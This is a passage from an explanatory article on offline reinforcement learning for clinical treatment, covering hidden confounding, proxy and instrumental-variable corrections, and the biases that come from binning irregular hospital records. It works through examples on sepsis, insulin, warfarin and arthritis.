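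This avoids multiplying weights over the whole stay. In a simplified model with two treatments, Bruns-Smith and Zhou proved that the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values grows only with the logarithm of $\Gamma$. The gap grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the effects of a patient's present state fade over time, but it can grow exponentially if they build up.

Estimating the worst outcomes is difficult, however. In simulations with 25 recorded variables, the mean squared error of a basic version rose from 0.69 at a $\Gamma$ of 2 to 433 at a $\Gamma$ of 15. A version designed to limit errors in the estimated cut-off for the worst outcomes kept the increase to between 0.41 and 2.7. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied their method to MIMIC-III sepsis records, which shows that it can run on real data but not that its ranges contain the true values.

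*Delphic* offline reinforcement learning, which Alizée Pace and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a set of models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about a hidden factor. It then lowers the value of treatments for which the models' estimates differ, without needing a fixed $\Gamma$. In the table's example, one model might attribute the 45.5% death rate to the treatment, and another might attribute it to hidden severity. Collecting more patients would not resolve this difference, so the penalty can remain where one based on sample size would vanish. But the penalty will be too small if none of the models includes a hidden factor as strong as severity.

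### Reconstructing severity from two imperfect signs

A range may be too wide to guide treatment, so some researchers try to remove the bias instead. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, express the problem with two formulas:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]=\sum_u\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\text{do}(a)]=\sum_u\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s)$$

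The upper line is the average reward $R$ among patients clinicians chose for action $a$. The lower line is what the average would be if everyone in state $s$ received $a$. The two averages differ only in the mix of hidden types. In the example, 90% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 50% of all patients.

*Proxy-variable* methods, also called proximal methods, correct the mix by using recorded signs of the hidden factor. Suppose that ambulance crews call ahead for 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. Triage nurses mark patients as urgent with the same frequencies. Clinicians respond to severity itself, and neither sign affects survival except through its link with severity. The records then look like this:

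| Patients | Marked urgent | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, crew called ahead | 78.4% | 48.8% |
| Treated, no call | 61.5% | 36.2% |
| Untreated, crew called ahead | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| Untreated, no call | 21.6% | 11.4% |

Among treated patients, the death rate rises by 0.75 percentage points for each extra point in the share marked urgent. Nurses marked 50% of all patients as urgent, 11.5 points less than the share among treated patients without a call. If the treated patients had been a typical mix, their death rate would have been 8.7 points lower, at 27.5% instead of 36.2%. The same steps give 35% for untreated patients. Both figures are exactly right, although no record shows who was severely ill.

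The method relies on the two signs being unrelated among patients of equal severity. Suppose nurses hear about the calls and become 10 percentage points more likely to mark a patient as urgent after a call and 10 points less likely without one. The estimates then become 35.6% with treatment and 26.0% without it, so the treatment looks harmful again. Hospital records generally can't rule out such a link.

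The signs must also distinguish all the relevant levels of the hidden factor. Two yes-or-no signs work here because severity has two levels, but they would not be enough for three. Mathematically, a table of probabilities linking the signs must have an inverse or meet a similar condition called *completeness*. Bruns-Smith and Zhou call such conditions unverifiable. Weak signs also magnify noise. With 2,000 patients, the corrected death rate for treatment has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, against 1.6 for the uncorrected rate.

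### Proxies over a whole hospital stay

Earlier and current measurements from a hospital stay can serve as two separate signs of a condition that was never recorded. For example, slow recovery yesterday and low activity today might both be signs of a patient's unrecorded frailty. Guy Tennenholtz, Uri Shalit and Shie Mannor used this idea for off-policy evaluation when part of the state is hidden. Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus developed it further as proximal reinforcement learning.

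Proxy methods that use past measurements work only if the hidden factor persists. If it changes independently at every step, as the memoryless assumption requires, past measurements contain no information about its current value. A hospital has to decide which assumption suits the disease before choosing a method, and the hidden factor may have both lasting and temporary parts.

In *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020) use states and actions themselves as proxies for the hidden factor. They prove that their estimate approaches a policy's true value as data accumulate, but the proof requires a suitable model of how the hidden factor relates to states and actions, and much of the difficulty lies in obtaining one.

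*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) adapts the approach to algorithms that first learn a model of how patients change, using past and present recorded states as the proxies. It tests the method on an artificial intensive-care task with four health states, three treatment intensities and a hidden risk level that is either low or high. The corrected policy's average return was about 1.4% higher than the uncorrected policy's, and the corrected model predicted later health states more accurately.

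The simulation only weakly supports the theory, because it breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The required inverse can exist only if there are as many possible observations as combinations of health state and hidden risk, but the task has four observations and eight combinations. The method also corrects only the rewards, so its probabilities of moving between health states still come from patients whom clinicians had sorted by risk. Much of the bias could therefore remain in sepsis, where the main reward comes at the end and depends on how the patient's condition develops.

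In their survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues include their own proxy-based algorithm, PACE, and report that it earned 65% more reward than standard learning under confounding. The tests used artificial problems whose designers knew what was hidden, so they can't show whether ordinary clinical notes would make good enough proxies.

### Information available for research but not at the bedside

Sometimes past records contain the confounder but the finished tool can't use it. A hospital might have detailed notes for research that aren't available in time for a decision, or it might bar a tool from using patients' socioeconomic details. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*.

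It may seem natural to delete such variables before training, since the policy won't have them later. That would turn a recorded confounder into a hidden one. Kim and colleagues instead keep the full history $H_t$ when they estimate clinicians' choices, and restrict only the new policy to the part available at the bedside, $H_t^X$. The importance weight at each step is

$$\frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t^X)}{\mu(A_t\mid H_t)}$$

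In the running example, suppose researchers know past patients' severity and want to estimate the death rate if everyone were treated. Each treated patient with severe illness gets a weight of 1/0.9, and each with mild illness gets 1/0.1. The estimated death rate is then 27.5%, which is correct. Without the severity data, every treated patient gets the same weight and the estimate returns to 45.5%.

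The tool still does worse than it would if it had the missing information. In the earlier example of a drug that helps gravely ill patients and harms the rest, a policy that can tell the two groups apart saves 80% of patients, while the best policy that cannot saves 75%. Kim and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall is this unavoidable loss plus an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of patients. The result requires good coverage and no other hidden confounders.

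They tested the method on synthetic data and on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, but not on real patient records. In the synthetic data, policies learned without the withheld variables got worse as confounding increased, while the new method stayed close to a learner with full information. In the Alzheimer's simulator, the two approaches produced policies of similar value. Giving the tool the disease subtype improved results by 6.05 reward units, while a cognitive test score and four biomarkers made almost no difference. A hospital could use the same calculation to judge which measurements are worth collecting before each decision.

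### Using records from another hospital

A hospital may have a different mix of patients from the one where a policy was learned, even if the treatment works the same way at both. In the example, if everyone is treated, 27.5% of patients die where half are severely ill, and 18.5% die where 30% are. Researchers could adjust for this difference if severity were recorded, but if it is hidden, they don't know how much the mix has changed.

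*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines proxy methods with rules for deciding what carries over between sites. A diagram marks which parts of the process, such as the mix of patients or the effect of a drug, may differ at each hospital. The method estimates each part from a site whose data can identify it, using proxies or other variables that help separate the treatment's effect from that of the hidden factor. It then chooses a policy pessimistically, allowing for uncertainty in the combined estimate.

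In the ambulance example, the death rate among treated patients at the first hospital rose by 0.75 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the share marked urgent. Nurses at the second hospital would mark 38% of patients as urgent, and the same line gives a death rate of 18.5% if everyone there were treated, which is correct. But this requires nurses at both hospitals to use the urgent mark in the same way. If nurses at the second hospital mark equally ill patients as urgent more often, the estimated death rate will be too high.

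Liao and colleagues prove bounds on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one at the new hospital. The bounds depend on coverage, differences between sites and completeness conditions like those of other proxy methods. Their numerical experiments support the method, but a hospital would still need evidence that its own proxies meet the completeness conditions. Data from more sites can supply missing treatments or a different mix of patients, but they do not help with a confounder that no site recorded or has a usable proxy for.

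## How does cutting records into time steps mislead the learner?

The way researchers prepare a complete record can create a hidden confounder. Clinicians measure and treat patients at irregular times, but the usual Bellman equation needs one state and one action per step. Most researchers therefore sort events into windows of equal length and summarise each window, which is called *binning*. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning, 43 of which forced their data into regular intervals. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour windows.

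### One drop in blood pressure

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure stays at 75 mmHg from 4:00 to 8:00, and she gets no vasopressor. Her pressure is 72 at 8:30 and 52 at 9:30, and her clinicians start a vasopressor at 9:40. Her pressure recovers to 66 at 10:30 and 74 at 11:30, then averages 76 from noon to 16:00 while the drug continues.

The four readings between 8:00 and noon average 66, just above the usual target of 65, so the binned record contains no low blood pressure at all. What the drug seems to have done depends on which window supplies the state:

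| Source of the state | Pressure before | Pressure after | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 52 | 74 | +22 |
| Same window as the drug | 66 | 76 | +10 |
| Window before the drug | 75 | 66 | −9 |

Averaging also makes different patients look alike. A second patient, whose pressure stayed at 66 all morning and who got no drug, has the same average as the first. If sudden drops signal danger, treated patients with an average of 66 will die more often than untreated ones, and the drug will look harmful. This is confounding by indication, and it occurs even though the database contains the reading of 52.

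Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, call this *discretization bias*. They simulated a system in which an action had a known effect on later measurements, kept about one measurement in five to imitate irregular records, and averaged the remaining measurements over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps. When actions did not depend on earlier measurements, every model estimated the effect correctly. When low measurements made an action more likely, the models with longer windows were biased, and with windows of 20 or 25 steps one of the two estimated effects had the wrong sign.

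Schulam and Saria kept the exact time of every action, so averaging the measurements was enough to cause the error. A continuous-time model gave the correct answer. Its task was easier than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers supplied the true value of everything except the action's effect.

### States that already include the treatment's effect

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) identified a misalignment between states and actions. A study may summarise a patient's condition over a whole time window and pair that summary with the treatment given during the same window. The summary is complete only when the window ends, and by then the treatment may have changed the patient's condition.

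Cutting records into time steps can hide a real benefit even if clinicians treat patients at random. Suppose blood pressure drops in a group of patients at the start of a window, and half of them get a vasopressor by chance. Pressure recovers by the end of the window in 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Of the patients whose pressure recovers, 90% survive, compared with 50% of the rest. The drug therefore raises survival from 66% to 82%.

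Now suppose the state is the blood pressure at the end of the window. Survival is 90% among patients whose pressure has recovered and 50% among those whose pressure is still low, whether or not they got the drug. The drug appears to do nothing, because its whole benefit is already in the state. The Bellman equation credits each action with the states that come after it, so the credit for the recovery goes to whatever treatment patients got in the previous window.

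A policy trained this way would also be hard to use. At noon, clinicians need a dose for the next four hours, but the policy has learned to match each four-hour summary with the dose given during those same four hours. If it copied the clinicians' response to the patient in the timeline, it would recommend starting the vasopressor at noon, after her pressure had recovered.

Shifting the actions by one step fixes this problem and requires no new data. The state from 4:00 to 8:00 is paired with the treatment from 8:00 to noon, so nothing in the state comes from after the decision. In the group with randomly assigned treatment, the learner then compares patients who had the same state before the treatment window, and it estimates the correct survival rates of 82% and 66%.

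### When a cause appears to follow its effect

The shift does not recover what happened within a window. In the timeline, it pairs the vasopressor with the normal pressure of 75 from the previous window, so the drop in pressure that led clinicians to give the drug appears to be caused by the drug.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this could happen with insulin. They used records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, for 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions, and looked for rate changes within four hours after a high or low glucose reading. Clinicians raised the rate after a high reading in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and lowered or stopped the infusion after a low reading in 2,049 cases, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

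They then divided the records into time windows and took each state from the window before the action. If a reading and the response to it fall in the same window, the reading becomes part of the next state and appears to follow the response. This happened to more than 70% of all pairs, even with one-hour windows, and the share rose as the windows got longer. Such a high share is expected given the short delays. If events fall at random within windows, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour window and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour one.

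Some reversed pairs would not mislead an algorithm. If a patient's glucose was already high in the previous window, the binned record still shows high glucose before the extra insulin. The count of reversed pairs therefore overstates how often the record shows a false reason for treatment. But averaging also hid many episodes of high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

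### A trial with 30 virtual patients

To test whether these distortions lead to worse treatment, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. The 30 virtual patients were ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, all with type 1 diabetes. The researchers used 18 for training, six for validation and six for the final test.

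Each simulated stay lasted up to 48 hours in steps of 10 minutes. It ended early if glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600. An algorithm trained by trial and error played the part of a competent but imperfect clinician. After each decision, its insulin rate stayed in place for a random period of between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers recorded 10 million steps and prepared the data in four ways:

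- with the original decision times
- with a separate decision every 10 minutes, even when the insulin rate had simply stayed the same
- in two-hour windows
- in four-hour windows

They trained behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL on each version, with 50 runs for each combination, and tested the policies on the six new patients. IQL and CQL did best with the original times, and both beat the simulated clinician. The 10-minute version came next, followed by the two-hour and four-hour versions. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times.

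Behaviour cloning gives the clearest sign of how binning does harm, because it only copies the clinician's doses and estimates no values. When it was trained on binned data, almost every stay ended early because of extreme glucose. The clinician was competent, so the harm must have come from how binning matched states to doses, or from using the copied doses on a different schedule.

The 10-minute version helps separate these two explanations. It averages nothing and reverses no pairs, yet its policies did worse than those trained on the original times. They were trained to make a new decision every 10 minutes, but in the test a dose could stay in place for two hours. They also did worse than expected when they could adjust the dose every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting one two-hour decision into 12 gives a policy more chances to make an error and reach unfamiliar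 states.

Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. The researchers compared FQE's estimates with the policies' returns in the simulator. For IQL and CQL, the estimates were fairly accurate with the original times and with the 10-minute version. With binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The policies had learned to choose doses that looked good in the binned records, and FQE learned from the same kind of records. Testing on other patients would not remove this error if researchers binned those patients' records the same way.

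The loss may differ in size in real hospitals. The simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real clinicians tend to return sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulator also describes a patient with only a few variables, so averaging glucose removes much of the information available to the policy. In a real intensive-care record, heart rate or a laboratory result might still show that something had happened.

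### Would shorter steps be enough?

Shorter windows lose less detail, and Sun and Tang tested whether they lead to better sepsis policies. They prepared four versions of the records of 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and paired each state with the treatment in the following window. They defined fluid doses per hour, so that each dose level meant the same rate of treatment at every step size. They trained BCQ on each version.

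A policy trained on four-hour steps would normally be scored on four-hour data, which makes it hard to compare with a policy trained on one-hour steps. Sun and Tang therefore scored every policy on all four versions of the data. To score a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated each recommendation for four steps. The table shows results for policies that used a fixed nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' choices. The scores are survival rates estimated by weighted importance sampling, with the effective sample size in brackets.

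| Step size in training | Scored on one-hour data | Scored on four-hour data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (48) | 94.9% (163) |
| 2 hours | 96.3% (47) | 94.9% (163) |
| 4 hours | 97.6% (26) | 94.9% (162) |
| 8 hours | 93.3% (50) | 94.4% (144) |

The clinicians' survival rate was 94.1%. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals overlap in both columns, and the scores on four-hour data are almost identical for the three shorter step sizes. The order also changed when Sun and Tang replaced the nearest-neighbour model with a neural network. On eight-hour data, four-hour policies scored 97.1%, compared with 93.6% for one-hour policies and 91.7% for two-hour policies.

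These small differences do not contradict the large ones in the diabetes simulator. Sun and Tang had no simulator to show what would happen to patients, so they had to score their policies on binned records. In the insulin experiment, scoring on binned records did not reveal the harm.

Shorter steps also make it harder to score a policy, because a 72-hour stay has 72 one-hour steps but only 18 four-hour steps. If clinicians made the recommended choice 90% of the time at each step, the share of patients who match the policy throughout would fall from 15% with four-hour steps to 0.05% with one-hour steps. The real drop would be smaller, since a dose often stays the same from one hour to the next. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the largest effective sample size was about 80 with one-hour steps and more than 350 with eight-hour steps.

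### Keeping the natural intervals

A *semi-Markov* model avoids the choice of step size by letting each decision last as long as it really did. If decision $k$ lasts for $\Delta t_k$ units of time, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q^*(s_k,a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t_k-1}\gamma^{i}\,r_{k,i}+\gamma^{\Delta t_k}\max_{a'}Q^*(s_{k+1},a')\right]$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the reward in the $i$-th unit of time after the decision. The sum collects the rewards until the next decision, and the discount on the next state depends on how much time has passed. With a discount of 0.99 per day, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.93 after a week and by 0.55 after 60 days. An ordinary Q-learning algorithm that treated each clinic visit as one step would multiply it by 0.99 in both cases.

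In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how to make this change in several offline algorithms, including BCQ. They applied it to warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, using records of 28,444 patients from four trials. Doctors adjust the dose to keep a measure of clotting time, the INR, between 2 and 3. Visits were one day to three months apart, averaging 23 days. At each visit, the doctor could keep the dose or change it by one of six amounts.

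When Fatemi and colleagues converted these records to daily steps, BCQ learned mostly to keep the dose unchanged. An average interval of 23 days between visits becomes one real decision followed by 22 artificial ones to keep the dose. Even if doctors changed the dose at half of all visits, changes would make up only about 2% of the daily decisions, and BCQ removes actions that are this rare compared with the most common one. The semi-Markov version of BCQ made choices much more like the doctors', with a slight preference for higher doses, so its policy is more plausible but not necessarily better for patients.

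Adding up the rewards in the semi-Markov model still requires INR values between visits. Fatemi and colleagues estimated these by assuming that the INR changed in a straight line from one visit to the next. They used the estimates only for the rewards, whereas the daily version also used them as patient states.

This model also doesn't recommend when the next visit should be. It learns which dose to give assuming that visits will follow the same pattern as before. If doctors asked patients they were worried about to return sooner, the time between visits partly reflects that worry. A hospital that adopted the policy and also changed its visit schedule could get different results.

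*Time After Time* (Wald, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to estimate the effect of changing when patients are treated. The method, Earliest Disagreement Q-Evaluation (EDQ), is a form of FQE for irregular times. It starts from a moment in a patient's record and samples a time at which the target policy would next have treated her. It then moves forward to that time or to the next recorded treatment, whichever is earlier.

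Suppose EDQ starts at noon, the target policy would give a drug at 12:40, and clinicians gave it at 13:10. Until 12:40, the patient's record is the same as it would have been under the target policy, so EDQ can use the recorded results. At 12:40, it adds the drug to the patient's history and uses the Q-function to estimate what would follow. If clinicians had given the drug at 12:20, EDQ would stop using the record then and continue from a history without the drug. EDQ's jumps through the record are short when treatment is frequent and long when it is rare, so nobody has to choose a step size.

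In one simulation, a patient's vital sign declined until a treatment raised it, and the aim was to predict the time of death. When the target policy treated patients ten times as quickly as the policy that produced the data, EDQ's normalised error was 0.22, against 0.31 for FQE with fixed steps. When both policies treated at the same fast rate, FQE's error was slightly lower, at 0.20 against 0.22. Wald and colleagues tested EDQ only on simulated patients. EDQ relies on continuous-time versions of coverage and exchangeability. Clinicians must sometimes have treated at the times the target policy would choose, and hidden reasons for treating early or late can still bias the result.

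### Missing measurements carry information

Clinicians also decide when to measure. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that clinicians often order tests because they already suspect a problem.

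The timing of a test can therefore be as informative as its result. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals usually collect blood in the early morning, so a test at another hour may mean that someone was worried. The time at which clinicians order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The same review describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels that was at least partly due to more frequent testing of sicker patients, though researchers first attributed it to biology.

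An algorithm's predictions can reflect clinicians' suspicions in this way without anyone intending it. University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis warning model from the software company Epic. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. Smith reports in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that predictions made once clinicians suspect sepsis are unlikely to make a difference.

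These traces of suspicion can be useful for learning treatment policies because they record part of what clinicians knew. In the earlier example of patients who look gravely ill at the bedside, suppose clinicians also order a lactate test, which helps show the severity of sepsis, for 80% of the gravely ill patients and 20% of the others. If the state includes whether they ordered the test, the vasopressor's apparent harm shrinks from eight percentage points to about three. The drug still looks harmful, as the treatment did with the imperfect severity flag.

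Filling each gap with an average or an earlier value removes this information unless the state also shows which values are missing. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from 21,233 sepsis patients, including markers for missing values and the time since each variable was last measured. Replacing the part of the model that handled these inputs with a simpler one that filled the gaps lowered the policy's estimated value from 0.27 to 0.20 under weighted per-decision importance sampling. The original part also modelled how variables interact, so the markers may not explain the whole difference, and both values were estimated from past records alone.

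A policy that relies on clinicians' testing habits may stop working if those habits change. For example, if a hospital starts measuring lactate in every patient to give the policy complete data, a lactate test no longer means that a clinician was worried, but the policy will still respond as if it did.

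## What else can be learned from clinicians' choices?

Learning from records depends on variation in clinicians' choices. Treatment varies widely in rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) studied 6,015 patients in a US registry from their first biologic or similarly targeted drug onwards. The most common first choice was a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein that drives inflammation, but later choices varied widely. Among patients who changed treatment many times, there were almost as many treatment sequences as patients. This variety lets researchers compare many policies but leaves few patients for each one.

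A comparison of treatments is misleading if doctors' choices vary because of unrecorded differences between patients, but it is closer to an experiment if they vary because of the doctors' habits.

### When treatment depends on the doctor

The treatment in the earlier example, which appeared to triple deaths, cuts them from 60% to 50% in severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% in mildly ill ones, but the records don't show severity. Suppose that half of the patients happen to see doctors who use the treatment readily, half see more cautious doctors, and both groups of doctors see the same mix of patients.

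| | Readier doctors | More cautious doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients treated | 98% | 82% |
| Mildly ill patients treated | 18% | 2% |
| All patients treated | 58% | 42% |
| Deaths among all patients | 29.65% | 30.85% |

Within each group of doctors, treated patients still die more often than untreated ones. But the readier doctors' patients die slightly less often overall, and the only relevant difference between the groups is how many patients got the treatment. Dividing one difference by the other gives its effect:

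$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[A\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid Z=0]}=\frac{29.65-30.85}{0.58-0.42}=-7.5$$

where $Y$ is the death rate in per cent, $A$ is treatment and $Z$ is 1 for the readier doctors. The treatment lowers deaths by 7.5 percentage points, which is exactly right, although nobody recorded severity.

Statisticians call $Z$ an *instrumental variable*. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) give three conditions for one in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*. The doctor's preference must influence which treatment patients get. The preference and the outcome must not share a cause that the analysis leaves uncontrolled, such as severity of illness when sicker patients seek out particular doctors. The preference must also affect the outcome only through the treatment.

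COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers designed to cause fewer stomach problems than older drugs, are one example. Doctors tended to give them to patients who were already at high risk of such problems, so the records showed more stomach complications among patients who took them. Adjusting for recorded risk factors did not fully remove the difference. Researchers have therefore used doctors' prescribing preferences to compare the two types of drug.

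Databases rarely record preferences, so researchers infer a doctor's preferences from their prescriptions to earlier patients. *The effects of prescribing varenicline on two‐year health outcomes*, a study of stop-smoking treatments, used each doctor's previous seven prescriptions. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* compared two kinds of diabetes drug using only the doctor's most recent prescription. A single prescription is a noisier sign of preference, but it reflects changes in habits sooner. *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions* (Davies, Gunnell and colleagues, 2013) examined whether earlier antidepressant prescriptions met the conditions for an instrument and considered them a potential one.

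### Small violations, large errors

In the example, the doctor's preference changes treatment for only 16% of patients, so dividing by 0.16 magnifies any other difference in death rates between the two groups of doctors about six times. If the doctors who treat more readily also work with better nurses, whose care lowers deaths by one percentage point, the treatment's apparent benefit grows from 7.5 points to 13.8. If instead 52% of those doctors' patients are severely ill, compared with 48% of the other doctors' patients, the treatment appears to raise deaths by 2.4 points. Walker and colleagues warn that an instrumental-variable estimate can be more biased than ordinary adjustment when its conditions fail.

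Sampling error grows in the same way. With 2,000 patients, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 56,000 patients.

Researchers can check only part of this. *Protocol for an observational cohort study investigating personalised medicine* uses the prescribing history of local health authorities in England as an instrument for diabetes treatment. In pilot data, that history strongly predicted treatment, and patients' recorded characteristics were balanced across it. The protocol notes that balance can't be checked for unmeasured characteristics. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* describes running the same analysis where the treatment should have no effect. If an effect appears anyway, something else differs between the groups.

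Even a valid instrument may estimate the treatment's benefit for a narrower group of patients than a treatment policy needs. If doctors disagreed only about mildly ill patients, the same calculation would give five points, the benefit for those patients alone. This interpretation also requires *monotonicity*, which here means that no patient would get the treatment from a cautious doctor but not from one who uses it more readily. Walker and colleagues report that surveys of doctors' preferences make a strict version of this assumption implausible.

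Repeated treatment is harder still, because the instrument has to predict treatment at every step. *Evaluating the Strength of Instrumental Variables in the Evaluation of Time‐Varying Treatments* (Tompsett and Gomes, 2026) studies this problem in diabetes care. Many later prescriptions repeat a drug that is working, so the doctor's preference has little influence on them. A doctor's preferences at different times are also correlated. The standard tests of an instrument's strength ignore this correlation, and Tompsett and Gomes propose a test that allows for it. They add that preference may reflect a clinic's resources or quality of care, which no test can rule out. Their method adds up the effects of treatment at each step to compare always treating with never treating. A sepsis policy would need separate estimates for many patient states and up to 18 steps.

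### Copying the average doctor

Behaviour cloning uses clinicians' choices without asking whether they worked. It fits a model that makes the recorded treatments as likely as possible, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i,t}\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

over all patients $i$ and steps $t$. With enough data and a flexible model, the result is the clinicians' average practice in each recorded state, including its mistakes.

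A common variation always recommends the most frequent choice. This removes mistakes that only a minority of clinicians make, but if most clinicians make the same mistake in some state, every patient in that state gets the wrong treatment. In the example of four vasopressor options, giving everyone the usual low dose would save 70% of patients, compared with 72% under the clinicians' own mix. The Singapore diabetes records show clinical inertia, with doctors leaving treatment unchanged at about half of visits with high blood sugar. A policy that follows the majority could recommend no change at every such visit.

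Behaviour cloning is still a necessary baseline. A cloned policy uses the same states, actions and time steps as a policy learned by reinforcement learning, but it ignores rewards. If the two do equally well, learning from rewards has added nothing useful. If the cloned policy does much worse than the clinicians it copies, the way researchers prepared the data is a likely cause, as it was in the insulin simulation with four-hour windows.

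### Choosing among common treatments

Matsson and colleagues build new policies directly from a model of what clinicians do. They use a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, and estimate how often clinicians chose each treatment in each group. The new policy keeps only the $k$ most common treatments:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in\text{top }k}\hat\mu(b\mid s)}$$

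if $a$ is one of the $k$, and 0 otherwise. With $k=1$, every patient in a group gets the usual treatment. An outcome-guided version picks whichever of the $k$ treatments had the best average result in the group.

Clinicians can read a decision tree and object to a particular rule, which is hard to do with a neural network. For arthritis, Matsson and colleagues used one tree to predict the first prescription, a second to predict whether a patient would switch treatment, and a third to predict the new treatment. Together, the trees predicted doctors' choices better than a neural network that used the patient's full history, but for sepsis the network was slightly better.

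BCQ also excludes rare treatments, and SPIBB copies clinicians where there are few examples. Choosing by rank is simpler, but the third most common treatment in a group can still be very rare. In the vasopressor example, the outcome-guided policy picks the medium dose with $k=2$. With $k=3$, it picks the high dose, which only 15 patients received. With $k=4$, it picks no drug, because of five patients who got none and happened to survive.

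The researchers tested these policies on 1,565 arthritis patients and 11,482 sepsis patients, and repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of each dataset. The arthritis reward is 10 minus a score of disease activity, so a reward of zero is the border between low and moderate activity. The sepsis reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The table gives average values estimated by weighted importance sampling, with the effective sample size in brackets.

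| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 (779) | 71.6 (2,297) |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (406) | 74.1 (64) |
| Three most common treatments | −0.5 (639) | 75.1 (629) |
| Best outcome among the three | 3.2 (17) | 85.3 (7) |
| BCQ | −1.8 (7) | 83.0 (19) |
| CQL | −0.9 (6) | 67.3 (7) |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (1.3) | 97.9 (1.6) |

Random treatment of sepsis scores higher than the clinicians, as it did in the tests by Luo and colleagues. Its estimated survival rate here is 99%, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The policies built from common treatments have much larger samples but smaller gains. For sepsis, limiting clinicians to their three most common choices raises estimated survival from 85.8% to 87.6%. With an effective sample size of 629, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due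 to chance.

The arthritis result is stronger statistically. Always using the most common treatment lowers average disease activity by an estimated 1.8 points, enough to move it from just above the border to just below. Hidden reasons for doctors' choices could still explain this. In one large group of patients, the tree's estimated chance of switching treatment is below 7%. A doctor who switches a patient from such a stable group may know about a side effect or a worsening that the state does not include. The patients who stay on their treatment would then be healthier than they look in the data, and the estimate would wrongly attribute their better health to the policy of staying.

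Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden confounding could inflate the estimated value of the outcome-guided policy in particular, because that policy selects treatments that were followed by good outcomes.

A readable model can also show where a proposed policy differs from what clinicians do. For his thesis, Matsson trained a neural network that describes sepsis care through ten real patients, called prototypes, and compared the AI Clinician with physicians on each. At the first decision, every patient most resembled one of two prototypes. One was relatively healthy. For the other, physicians' fluid doses varied widely, and the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors much more aggressively than physicians did. An intensive-care doctor can judge whether that advice makes sense for such a patient, even when there is too little data to evaluate it statistically.

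### Do good outcomes identify good decisions?

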